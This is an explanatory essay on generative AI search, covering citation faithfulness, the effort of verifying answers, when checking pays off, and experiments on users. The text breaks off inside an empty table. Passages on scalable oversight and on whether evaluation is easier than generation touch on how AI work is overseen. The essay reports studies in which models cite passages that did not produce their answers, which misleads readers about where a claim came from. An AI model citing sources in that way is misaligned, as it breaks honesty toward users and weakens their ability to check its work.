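# How generative AI shifts the work of knowing from finding sources to checking answers

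## How a generated answer differs from a page of search results

A search engine answers a question with a ranked list of links to web pages, and the user has to find useful pages in the list, read them and put an answer together. Generative AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and the AI Overviews that Google places above the links on many of its results pages, write a finished answer within seconds. The user then has to decide whether to believe it.

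Epistemic labor is the work of coming to know something by finding, reading, judging and combining sources. Verification is the narrower task of checking whether a given claim is true, or whether its cited source supports it. A source supports a claim if a careful reader would conclude that the source says so. A source can support a false claim, because the source itself can be wrong.

### One question by search

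A patient who has just started simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, might want to know whether grapefruit is safe to eat with it. Grapefruit blocks an enzyme in the gut that breaks simvastatin down, so more of the drug reaches the blood. If the patient types a few words into a search engine, they get about ten links, each with a snippet of text.

A search engine ranks results before the reader sees them, mainly by relevance and the authority of the source, and most people follow that ranking. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) cites earlier studies in which users rarely looked past the first ten results and often not past the third.

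From there, the patient has to make the judgments. One link leads to a national health service, another to a supplement shop, and another to a forum where somebody has eaten grapefruit with statins for years and feels fine. The patient chooses which to open partly by asking who wrote the page and why. One page may then warn against grapefruit with statins in general, and another only with some of them. By comparing the two, the patient learns that statins differ in this respect (grapefruit hardly affects pravastatin, for instance). The patient may also notice that neither page mentions how much juice it takes, and search again.

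Some people, such as a patient in a hurry, read only the top snippet on a page of search results. *Beyond Tools* (2025), an article on AI in education, therefore overstates the case when it says that search engines required people to gather sources, evaluate their credibility and assemble an interpretation. *Position* (2026), an essay on AI as an extension of the mind, makes the more careful claim that a visible list of competing sources encouraged comparison.

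### How a language model composes an answer

Now the patient asks a chatbot. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that developers tune until it predicts well how text continues. Given the question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After "grapefruit can raise the level of simvastatin in the", for example, "blood" is far more likely than "garden". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model further to make its answers helpful and accurate, but it still writes one token at a time.

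The model does not look up facts at any step in that loop. Whatever the training text contained about simvastatin is now spread across the model's parameters, usually with no record of the page it came from. When the model writes a reference from memory, it predicts that text too, so the reference may be to a work that does not exist.

A model's memory works well for stable, famous facts. Kirsten and colleagues put 249 questions about capital cities to five generative systems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with an optional search tool, answered every question correctly without running a search. The only mistake came from AI Overviews, which cited about six pages per question and named Atlanta as the capital of the country Georgia. Memory is less reliable for recent events. When asked about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death soon after the news broke, the same GPT-4o set-up reported that he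 was alive.

Retrieval before writing is the usual remedy, under the name retrieval-augmented generation. In its developer guide to search-backed answers, Google sets out the steps:

1. The user's question reaches the model.
2. The model determines whether a search could improve the answer.
3. If so, it generates one or more search queries and runs them.
4. It processes the results and composes a reply.
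5. The reply comes back with links, each tied to a particular stretch of text.

The retrieved material becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a page that names simvastatin makes the model more likely to name it too. In Google's example, the model answers a question about who won the Euro 2024 football championship in two sentences, with a link to Al Jazeera for the first and a link to UEFA, the European football body, for the second.

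Generative AI tools often turn the user's question into different search queries. In an example from Google's guidance for website owners, Google's model splits a question about a lawn full of weeds into simultaneous searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes similar rewriting, which can also use saved details about the user, so a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco.

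A system that searches for both simvastatin and statins in general may pick up the difference between the drugs, which a hurried searcher misses, and this can help the patient. It can also draw on results further down the rankings than people do. Kirsten and colleagues found that, on average, 53 percent of the web domains behind an AI Overview were outside Google's top ten ordinary results, and 27 percent were outside the top hundred. The number of pages retrieved per query ranged from 14 for Perplexity's Sonar to less than one for GPT-4o with its optional search tool.

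### What a link beside a sentence shows

The link after a sentence in a generated answer is often where the sentence came from, but the process doesn't guarantee this, even though readers naturally assume it.

The system may not have searched before answering. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined the logs of about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave in March and April 2025. The logs showed no page visits for 15.6 percent of the answers. Of the links that GPT-4o models provided, 7 percent pointed to pages absent from the log. The models may have visited some of those pages, because the logs may be incomplete (Strauss and colleagues suspect OpenAI of trimming its own). Sonar's median answer, by contrast, drew on ten logged sites but cited only five, so readers could not see half the sites that may have influenced the text.

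A system can also look for links while it writes, or afterwards. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes models that identify additional supporting pages while generating a response. Such a page may support a sentence well even if the model didn't use it to write that sentence.

Even a model that writes its own links, with the pages in its input, may link a page to a statement it would have written without it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful only if the page also helped cause it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany could produce "Berlin" from training alone and then cite a retrieved page that says the same, and the citation would look no different to the reader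 from a faithful one.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often a model switched its citation to another passage when that passage repeated some of the model's own words. They gave a small open model a question and five passages, and had it end every sentence with one citation. Then they copied four words from the model's sentence onto the end of a passage it had not cited, and ran it again. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first named Heath Ledger and cited the article on Ledger. After the edit, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the edited passage in 9 to 15 percent of cited sentences. On a set based on other web pages, it moved in about 3 percent. Three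 further models, which developers had trained with rewards for correct answers, did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model citing the doctored passage is arguably following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage now contains the words. They did not check by hand how often this explains the switch. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported a rate of up to 57 percent for a larger model, but they counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan found that such words reappear in 60 to 74 percent of answers even when nothing is planted. The two rates are not comparable because the experiments used different models and scoring. Either experiment is enough to show that a model can cite a passage because its wording matches the answer, even when the answer came from elsewhere.

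When a generated answer warns a patient against grapefruit with simvastatin and links to a health service page, opening the page can show whether it supports the warning, but not whether the warning came from it. If the page does support the warning, then for most purposes its origin does not matter to the patient. It matters when the patient takes the link as evidence of how the answer was produced, and assumes that the answer drew on all of the health service's advice, including exceptions and doses.

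### Judgments made out of sight

The two routes divide the judgments differently.

| Judgment | Search | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for | The person words each query | The system may rewrite the question into several queries |
| Which sources to use | The engine ranks, the person picks | The system picks and may show only some |
| Who wrote this | The site's name precedes the reading | The answer comes first, and the source is a click or hover away |
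| Do the sources agree | The person compares pages | The system merges them into one text |
| What is missing | Gaps can show up between pages | The text gives little sign of what it left out |
| When to stop | The person decides | The system has already stopped |

For *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems. GPT-4o mini with web search cited a median of three sources per answer. Social media and forums made up 0.1 percent of its citations, compared with 13.4 percent of Google's ordinary results. Encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27.3 percent, compared with about 10 percent for Google. That is probably an improvement for a question about a drug interaction, but a forum may be the best source on how a particular phone holds up after two years. The summaries also made less use of the social media pages they cited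 than of other sources, so the list of links is a poor guide to how much the answer relied on each page.

Generated answers can also leave out expressions of doubt. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5 percent of the words when GPT-4o mini answered from memory, 1.5 percent when it searched first, and 1.0 percent in AI Overviews. These figures are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they appear, because the search-backed GPT answers were longer. By rough arithmetic, the average one still contained about two tentative words, and words of certainty also became rarer. AI Overviews run on a different model, which makes that comparison less reliable still. Even so, a reader can't tell from an unhedged sentence whether the underlying pages expressed doubt.

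Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, distinguish search results from chatbot answers by the purpose of their links. A search engine relies on the linked sites to establish their own credibility, while a chatbot selects references to support its answer. A page that disagrees therefore fits much less naturally among a chatbot's references than in a list of search results. All nine chatbots they examined in July 2025 placed references within the text, and most showed a preview on hover, so readers can still easily ask who wrote something.

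Asking the same question again does not reliably expose a weak answer either. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that call for "yes", "no" or "neither", then repeated them five minutes later, and up to 27 percent of the answers changed. A change is a useful warning, but a system may also give the same wrong answer twice.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of "Epistemia," a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people have an answer without having judged it. The concern has some merit, though few people mind getting a finished answer from a pharmacist. Patients have reasons to trust a pharmacist, such as a license and years of training, that do not depend on how well the pharmacist talks. They need reasons of that kind to trust a chatbot's answer too, and a record of accuracy on similar questions could provide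 some. Without such reasons, they have to check the answer.

### Accepting, rejecting and checking

Both companies leave that last step to the user. OpenAI warns that citations can be wrong and advises opening the source to see whether it supports the answer. Google acknowledges that AI Mode, its conversational form of search, may misinterpret web content or miss context. For the grapefruit question, checking means opening the linked page, finding the passage on simvastatin and comparing it with the answer. If the page looks doubtful, the patient has to search for another source. Whether checking takes less effort than searching in the first place depends on the question, though *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) treats verification as the scarce resource now that plausible text takes almost no effort to produce.

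Many results pages now show an AI answer alongside ordinary links, so readers usually have the means to check it. But as Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) point out in *The Decision to Verify*, readers still have to decide to do so. They can err by accepting a wrong AI answer, which is called overreliance, or by rejecting a right one, which is called underreliance. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right nine times in ten will be right equally often but will catch none of its mistakes.

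Developers face the same problem when an AI system produces work they cannot easily judge. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let overseers judge and steer AI systems more capable than themselves.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how well people check generated answers. Theoretical work can predict when checking should take less effort than finding, but not whether people will check. Comparative experiments give people the same task with a search engine or a chatbot, and traffic data track the effects on websites. Audits measure how often systems' answers and citations are wrong, without involving users. Surveys record what people say they check, and logs record what they open. Detection experiments address the central question most directly, because the researchers know which answers are wrong and can count how many wrong answers people reject. Records of failures, such as court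 filings that cite invented cases, show that professionals missed some errors, but not how many others they caught. Teaching trials test whether training improves checking. In oversight experiments, people or weaker models judge the work of stronger models, usually on tasks where the researchers already have the right answer.

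## When checking is cheaper than finding, and when it is not

Asking a chatbot saves work only if checking its answer takes less effort than finding the answer would have. The generation-verification gap is the difference in effort between producing a correct answer and checking a proposed one. The gap is huge for some questions, but for others checking is harder than finding the answer.

### A hard search and a quick check

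The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how much the map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has an inverse, so two different inputs never give the same output.

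In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which came out of work with the company's model Claude Fable. The map takes three numbers x, y and z and returns these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The mathematician Terence Tao sets out the check in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The determinant is −2 at every point, as the conjecture requires. But the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can do part of this by hand. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, the last expression is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is zero.

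Finding the map was much harder. The determinant of a map this complicated could contain more than 1,300 terms besides the constant, and every one of them has to cancel. Each of the three expressions has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map. (The post puts the number of terms at 1,299, but the formula beside it comes to 1,329. The slip makes no difference to the argument.)

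Anyone could run the check, so people didn't have to trust Alpöge or the model. The announcement was a jokey post on X, which Monash Lens quotes in the headline *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, using Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step. Their proof has the same date as the announcement.

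Asking a chatbot was less reliable than doing the calculation. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before a counterexample was found. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open.

A successful check doesn't explain why a result is true, and Tao wrote the post to work that out. In Tao's account, the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, so there are three ways to split one off, which is why three inputs share an output. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step.

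The check is quick partly because a single counterexample refutes a claim about all maps. Proving the conjecture would have required an argument that covered every map. The question remains open in two dimensions.

### Where checking costs as much as finding

Omissions raise the same difficulty in everyday questions. Suppose the patient on simvastatin asks a chatbot which foods and medicines to avoid, and gets a list of four. The links may confirm all four, but to find out whether a fifth is missing, the patient has to go through the sources as if compiling the list from scratch.

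Summaries of many sources also take a lot of work to check. A careful reader has to compare each statement with its source, then read the sources in full to judge whether the summary represents them fairly. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

Answers can also be harder to check when the source is a video. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, examined answers in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited YouTube videos. They argue that very few users would search a long video for one detail when the claim already sounds authoritative, so the citation works mainly as a signal of trust. That is a guess about users, since the audit measured only whether the videos supported the claims. But the most common failures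 were overstatements and specific details that weren't in the video, such as an exact percentage, and a viewer has to watch the whole video to be sure a percentage is missing.

No source can confirm a forecast when it is made. A user can check the data and reasoning behind a prediction of next year's house prices, but has to wait a year to check the prices. Even then, one outcome reveals little about whether "a 70 percent chance" was a good estimate. Some claims about the present are just as slow to test. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which someone can propose in seconds but which takes years to evaluate.

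Sometimes people can't judge the quality of a product or service even after using it. Economists call these credence goods, and car repair is the usual example. The driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. Advice from a professional or a chatbot is often like this. Someone who follows a chatbot's suggestion about a pension may never learn how much better off they would have been with better advice.

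### The dispute over how general the gap is

Jan Leike has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) describes "evaluation is easier than generation" as a very general principle. In a talk a few months later, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike gave examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose a phone they couldn't build. Programmers can confirm a bug that somebody points out much more easily than they can find it themselves.

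Leike also appealed to computer science, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly and P is the class it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. This supports the principle for problems in NP, but those are by definition the ones with quick checks. For other problems, checking can be harder than finding. It is easy to write a program that stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

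That reversal may matter less in practice than it seems. A customer who receives a program they can't understand can send it back and ask for a simpler one. The same policy works with chatbots, though it means rejecting some correct answers.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one for many of the tasks people care about, including alignment research. He concedes exceptions such as cryptography, where encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. Asked about harder kinds of evaluation, he doubted whether society has a good way to tell which economic policies are good.

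Wei lists tasks that take as long to check as to solve, or longer. Wei's main claim, called the verifier's law, is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, and when checks are fast, can run in parallel, track quality closely, and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

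Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to score, as Wei acknowledges, so there are few hard-to-score ones for comparison. The law is still plausible for training that relies on automatic scoring, and AI's record in mathematics fits it well.

Wei also shows that people can make answers easier to check by preparing in advance. Checking somebody else's code by reading it is tedious, but a good set of tests can check each new program in seconds. An answer key does the same for a mathematics competition. Somebody has to write the tests or the key first, which makes more sense for a question that comes up thousands of times than for one that a single person asks once.

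John Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that checking is usually hard. The post replies to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who thinks checking is generally the easier task. Wentworth expects that research into almost any household purchase, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or a refrigerator, would turn up flaws well worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. Wentworth expects work delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way, because people won't know what to look for.

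The comments under the post describe cases that are harder to check. If a hundred workers each build one part of a product and the product fails, a worker may not be able to tell whether their own part was to blame. A customer who receives a large piece of code from a contractor may not be able to tell whether it has security holes. Wei's essay uses a website like Instagram as an example of easy checking, because any layperson can quickly see whether it works. But a layperson who sees the photos load still can't tell whether the site leaks passwords.

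Wentworth bases the household goods example on expectation rather than a count, and accepts that testing it would be very costly. One commenter reports the opposite experience, saying that research into popular products mostly turned up clever features the commenter had missed. The commenter adds that shoppers only need to make a good choice in the little time they have.

Leike and Wentworth disagree partly because they compare different things. Leike compares choosing a phone with building one, and choosing is plainly easier. Wentworth asks whether the choice is good enough, and it may not be, no matter how hard phones are to build. Wentworth's question matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, because a check can take far less work than a search and still miss most errors.

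Leike's later *Alignment is not solved* (2026) gives this concern somewhat more weight. It reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a clear test of success, even though Leike's team focused its research on supervising them for much of 2025. Leike counts automated alignment research among these tasks, but expects that human experts can follow the work of an AI researcher at roughly their own level.

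### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule brings these considerations together. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. A check prevents the loss only when the answer is wrong and the check catches it, so on average it saves p × d × L. A person who wants to keep their own costs down should check when

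**p · d · L > c**

Suppose an office worker uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions. Each wrong answer costs the office $20, and each check takes 50 cents' worth of time and catches 70 percent of errors. Checking saves money when p, the probability that an answer is wrong, is above 0.50 / (0.7 × 20), or about 0.036.

| Chance of error (p) | Average saving from a check | Worth checking? | Expected cost per answer | Wrong answers that get through |
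|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.40 | Yes | $1.10 | 3.0% |
| 4% | $0.56 | Yes | $0.74 | 1.2% |
| 3.5% | $0.49 | No | $0.70 | 3.5% |
| 1% | $0.14 | No | $0.20 | 1.0% |

At an error rate of 10 percent, the worker checks every answer and 3 percent are still wrong. The expected cost per answer is $1.10, with 50 cents for the check and 60 cents for the remaining errors. When a better chatbot lowers the error rate to 3.5 percent, the worker sensibly stops checking. The expected cost falls to $0.70, but customers now receive 35 wrong answers per thousand instead of 30.

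The customers are worse off because L covers only the office's loss. If each error also costs the customer $20, the total loss is $40 and checking pays whenever p is above about 0.018. If the worker checked every answer from the better chatbot, only about 10 or 11 wrong answers per thousand would get through. The worker has no financial reason to do so unless customers complain or the employer requires it.

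The example shows how a more accurate system can leave more errors in circulation when people respond by checking less. This doesn't always happen, because once the error rate falls below 3 percent, customers are better off than they were with the original chatbot, even if nobody checks. The example also simplifies behavior, since real workers don't calculate a threshold and stop checking on the day the system crosses it.

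Checks can also reject right answers. If a check rejects 2 percent of them and each such rejection costs $5, the threshold in the example rises from 3.6 to about 4.3 percent.

Long answers need separate treatment because small error rates add up. If an answer makes 20 independent claims and each is 97 percent reliable, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97^20, or about 54 percent. A 3 percent error rate is below the threshold in the office example, so the worker would check none of the claims, and nearly half of such answers would contain a mistake. Checking all 20 would cost $10 and raise the chance of a fully correct answer to about 83 percent. In practice, errors often cluster because one misread source can spoil several claims. For the same average error rate, clustering makes a fully correct answer more likely.

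If the verifier's law is right and AI systems improve fastest on tasks that are easy to verify, errors will first become less likely where checking is already easy. The remaining errors will then be concentrated in the tasks that are hardest to check.

### Trusting a speaker without checking

People who skip a check may still have good reasons to believe what they hear. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim without evidence for it, as long as they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig himself believed that smoking causes lung cancer on this basis.

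Hardwig goes further, arguing that people who insist on thinking for themselves about everything end up with worse beliefs, because nobody has the time or training to investigate every belief they hold. A patient can check a cardiologist's reputation by asking other doctors, but then the patient is relying on those doctors too. The chain of trust also has to end with someone who has the evidence.

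A generated answer can break that chain. Hardwig's layperson trusts the expert because the expert has done the necessary inquiry. A chatbot may have consulted no sources, even when its answer includes links. A reader who opens a linked page and finds that a cardiologist wrote it and that it supports the sentence in the answer can restore the chain by trusting the cardiologist instead of the chatbot.

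In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. All five can help when judging human experts, but some work badly when judging a fluent language model.

A novice can use arguments in two ways. If the novice can judge the premises and see that they support the conclusion, the argument justifies the belief directly, whoever offers it. The Jacobian counterexample does this for anyone who can do the algebra. More often the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric: only a specialist can tell whether they are true. The novice may then judge how the experts argue, noticing, for instance, that one answers every objection while the other doesn't. Goldman warns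 that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of expertise even in people, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce them too. A chatbot produces them on almost any subject and for either side of a question, so in its case they are very weak evidence of expertise.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether a model's explanations help people judge its answers. They asked 19 undergraduates whether answers to competition mathematics problems were right. The students were correct 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the explanation. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

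In a larger comparison that used AI models as raters, the most accurate systems tended to write the explanations that were least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The weakness was mainly in explanations of wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes all explanations more fluent and so removes clues to mistakes.

Agreement from other experts is weaker evidence when they aren't independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so even a thousand of them agreeing adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Asking the same model again, or a second model trained on much of the same text, carries some of this risk. A list of links can have the same flaw if the pages were copied from one another.

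A model's test scores are the nearest thing it has to credentials. A medical license is informative because people who pass the exams have usually learned much that the exams don't cover. That inference is weaker for a language model, which can answer every question about capital cities and still describe a dead boxer as alive. Readers can still consider the interests behind an answer, but these mostly belong to the company that runs the model, which may profit from answers that keep users coming back.

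Track records are the best guide to whether a chatbot's answers can be trusted. Few people could ask their doctor a thousand test questions, but researchers can do that with a chatbot in an afternoon. The record has to cover similar questions and the same version of the system, and companies replace their models every few months. It also has to come from questions whose answers somebody can establish, so track records are least available for forecasts and credence goods.

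Most people don't work through a list like Goldman's. Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans have mental mechanisms for screening what others tell them. People consider whether the speaker is competent and honest, and whether the message fits what they already believe. A chatbot's mistakes can easily fit what the user already believes, because its training favors text that sounds plausible. The user has no face or personal history from which to judge the chatbot's competence and honesty, and may judge them by how well the answer reads.

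### The numbers the rule needs

Under this rule, whether checking is worthwhile varies across realistic values of p, d and c. If the office worker's checks catch 20 percent of errors instead of 70, the threshold rises from 3.6 to 12.5 percent, and checking is no longer worthwhile even with the chatbot that is wrong one time in ten. If a check means watching a long video and costs $5, the threshold is about 36 percent.

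These values can't be derived from theory, and users will struggle to estimate them. A system's overall error rate may be far from its error rate on a particular question. The effort a check takes depends on the reader's skill as well as the source, and people may misjudge it before they start. d is the hardest to learn from experience, because people often never find out about the errors they missed, but detection experiments can measure it directly.

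## Who pays: users and sources under search and under generation

The rule for when to check an answer includes only the check's value to the person making it, but visiting a source can also benefit its publisher. When the patient on simvastatin opens a health page to check a chatbot's warning, the publisher gets a chance to show an advertisement, sell a subscription or ask for a donation. If the patient believes the chatbot without checking, the publisher gets nothing, even if the warning came from its page.

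Under search, readers usually had to open a page to get their answer, so sources got visits even though readers weren't trying to support them. With a generated answer, readers don't have to open the page. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how much effort readers actually save, what they miss by skipping the pages, and how much the owners of the pages lose.

### What users save

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people in the US to imagine that they ran an urban delivery service and had to choose one SUV from each of several pairs. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. Some participants used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing. The others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which generated answers from its training and gave no links.

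A choice took about 3.4 minutes with the search engine and 1.6 minutes with the model. People using the model asked fewer but more detailed questions (1.9 per choice on average, against 2.5 for people using search), often naming both vehicles and asking directly for the ratio. On the first four choices, model users were right 95 percent of the time and search users 92 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

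The fifth choice involved a Toyota 4Runner, which the researchers picked because the model tended to give its cargo space with the seats up when the task called for seats down. Searchers were still right 93 percent of the time, but the model's users were right only 47 percent of the time. Of the 51 people who used the model, 23 asked a single question, got a wrong answer and acted on it. Nobody who got a wrong answer looked up any of the vehicles again. The 11 people who asked four or more questions all got accurate replies and chose correctly, so working in small steps kept them from encountering the error. Afterwards, searchers and the model's users rated their results about equally reliable, and the model's users enjoyed the task much more.

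Suppose one question in twenty is like the 4Runner question, and the two tools do equally well on the rest. Over a hundred questions, using the model would save about three hours and add about two wrong choices. Somebody comparing phones might accept that, but somebody comparing drug doses should not. The experiment doesn't show how common such questions really are, because the researchers chose a hard case on purpose. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, and a current chatbot would probably look the measurements up. The findings about participants' behavior may be less outdated, since nothing about the wrong answers made people suspicious.

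In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to give users a reason for suspicion by coloring a measurement red when the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less. Without the coloring, 26 percent of participants got the hard choice right, compared with 53 percent of those who saw only red marks and 58 percent of those who also saw the other figures marked green. Most people who saw the colors asked a follow-up question, while most of the others decided after one question.

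That is a large effect from a simple cue, but the conditions favored the cue. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query on the hard choice, so the red marks and the errors mostly coincided. A cue that misses confident mistakes would help less. Even under these conditions, more than four in ten people who saw the warning chose the wrong car.

*A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, in which about 1,500 people in the US used either ChatGPT or Google to pick the best of three smartphones or three theme parks against set criteria. The ChatGPT users were faster and more often right. According to the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, 59 percent of ChatGPT users found the right theme park, compared with 39 percent of Google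 users. Guessing would have been right 33 percent of the time, so the Google users gained very little from their research on that task.

Only 12 percent of the ChatGPT users opened an outside website, against 73 percent of the Google users. The ChatGPT users still did better on the theme parks, so reading sources is not always safer. But two in five of them got the wrong park, and few ChatGPT users had opened a page where they might have found the error. Participants still said they would rather use Google in future, which the researchers attributed partly to habit and trust.

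Generation doesn't always save time. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked New York and New Jersey residents to find an event they would like to attend among several thousand Ticketmaster listings. Some participants used menus for date and type, some used a chatbot restricted to the same listings, and some had both. To make the choice matter, the researchers gave participants a chance to win real tickets. They used a procedure that rewards honest valuations to measure how much each person valued the chosen event.

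Chatbot users took 26 percent longer than the others, and people with both tools valued their chosen event about 22 percent more than people with only the chatbot. Newer and more capable models made no significant difference. People who already had a particular artist or team in mind did fine with the chatbot, but those who were just browsing had trouble because they had no menu showing the available events. They asked for kinds of events that the catalog didn't contain, or searched too narrowly.

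Allu and Kagan also found that when people chatted, they put more effort into writing prompts and less into examining the results. They often took one of the first suggestions. So people still had to work to find things, which left them less energy to judge what they found.

These experiments are reasonably consistent if the saving depends on the question. A generated answer saves the most when someone knows exactly what they want and the facts are scattered across several pages, and the least when they need to look around before they know what to ask.

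### What users learn, and what they pass on

A person who reads three pages to answer one question may also learn other things. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, argue that summaries remove this benefit even when they contain the same facts, because the reader no longer has to find and combine the sources.

Seven experiments with 10,462 participants tested the idea. In the first, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They learned about the subject through either ChatGPT or Google, then wrote the advice.

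Across the experiments, people who learned from AI spent less time on the results and felt that they had learned less deeply. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that their advice was also shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like other people's advice. People may feel they know a subject less well just because they worked less hard at it. The advice is better evidence, since the researchers could compare the texts directly. Shorter advice isn't necessarily worse, though, and some readers may prefer it.

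Someone who asks a chatbot a question and passes the reply on to a friend decides on the friend's behalf whether to check it, much like an office worker whose customers bear part of the harm from wrong answers. The friend may not know that a chatbot was involved, and so have no particular reason to check.

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, looked for the same loss of depth and didn't find it. They gave 194 people a debated question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and had them research it with either a search engine or a chatbot. Before and after, the participants listed arguments for and against and explained their own position. The researchers expected chatbot users to come up with fewer new arguments and to reason less critically. Neither difference was significant, and the chatbot users spent longer with their tool than the search users did.

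With fewer than 200 people, this experiment could easily have missed an effect of moderate size, so it doesn't overturn Melumad and Yun's result. The topics were also familiar, and most adults have already heard the main arguments about them. Still, the experiment suggests that the loss isn't automatic. A person who keeps asking a chatbot for the other side's case does some of the comparing that search used to require.

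### What AI Overviews cost the sites below them

Since Google introduced AI Overviews, publishers have complained that readers stop at the summary. Most early estimates compared searches that showed an Overview with searches that didn't, or traffic before and after the launch. Neither comparison can separate the effect of the Overview from everything else that differed. For example, Google shows Overviews mostly on questions of fact, and people may click less on results for those questions anyway.

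Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, got around the problem by removing Overviews at random. They recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them use a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one group, the extension hid any Overviews. It also moved the other results up so that no gap showed, according to their April draft, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). A control group saw Google's pages as usual, and a third group went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query.

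PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* reports the results from the June 2026 revision, which differ slightly from the April figures. The two main groups, 770 people in total, made 68,089 searches, about 41 percent of which triggered an Overview. The table shows what happened on those searches.

| On searches that triggered an Overview | Overview hidden | Overview shown | Relative change |
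|---|---|---|---|
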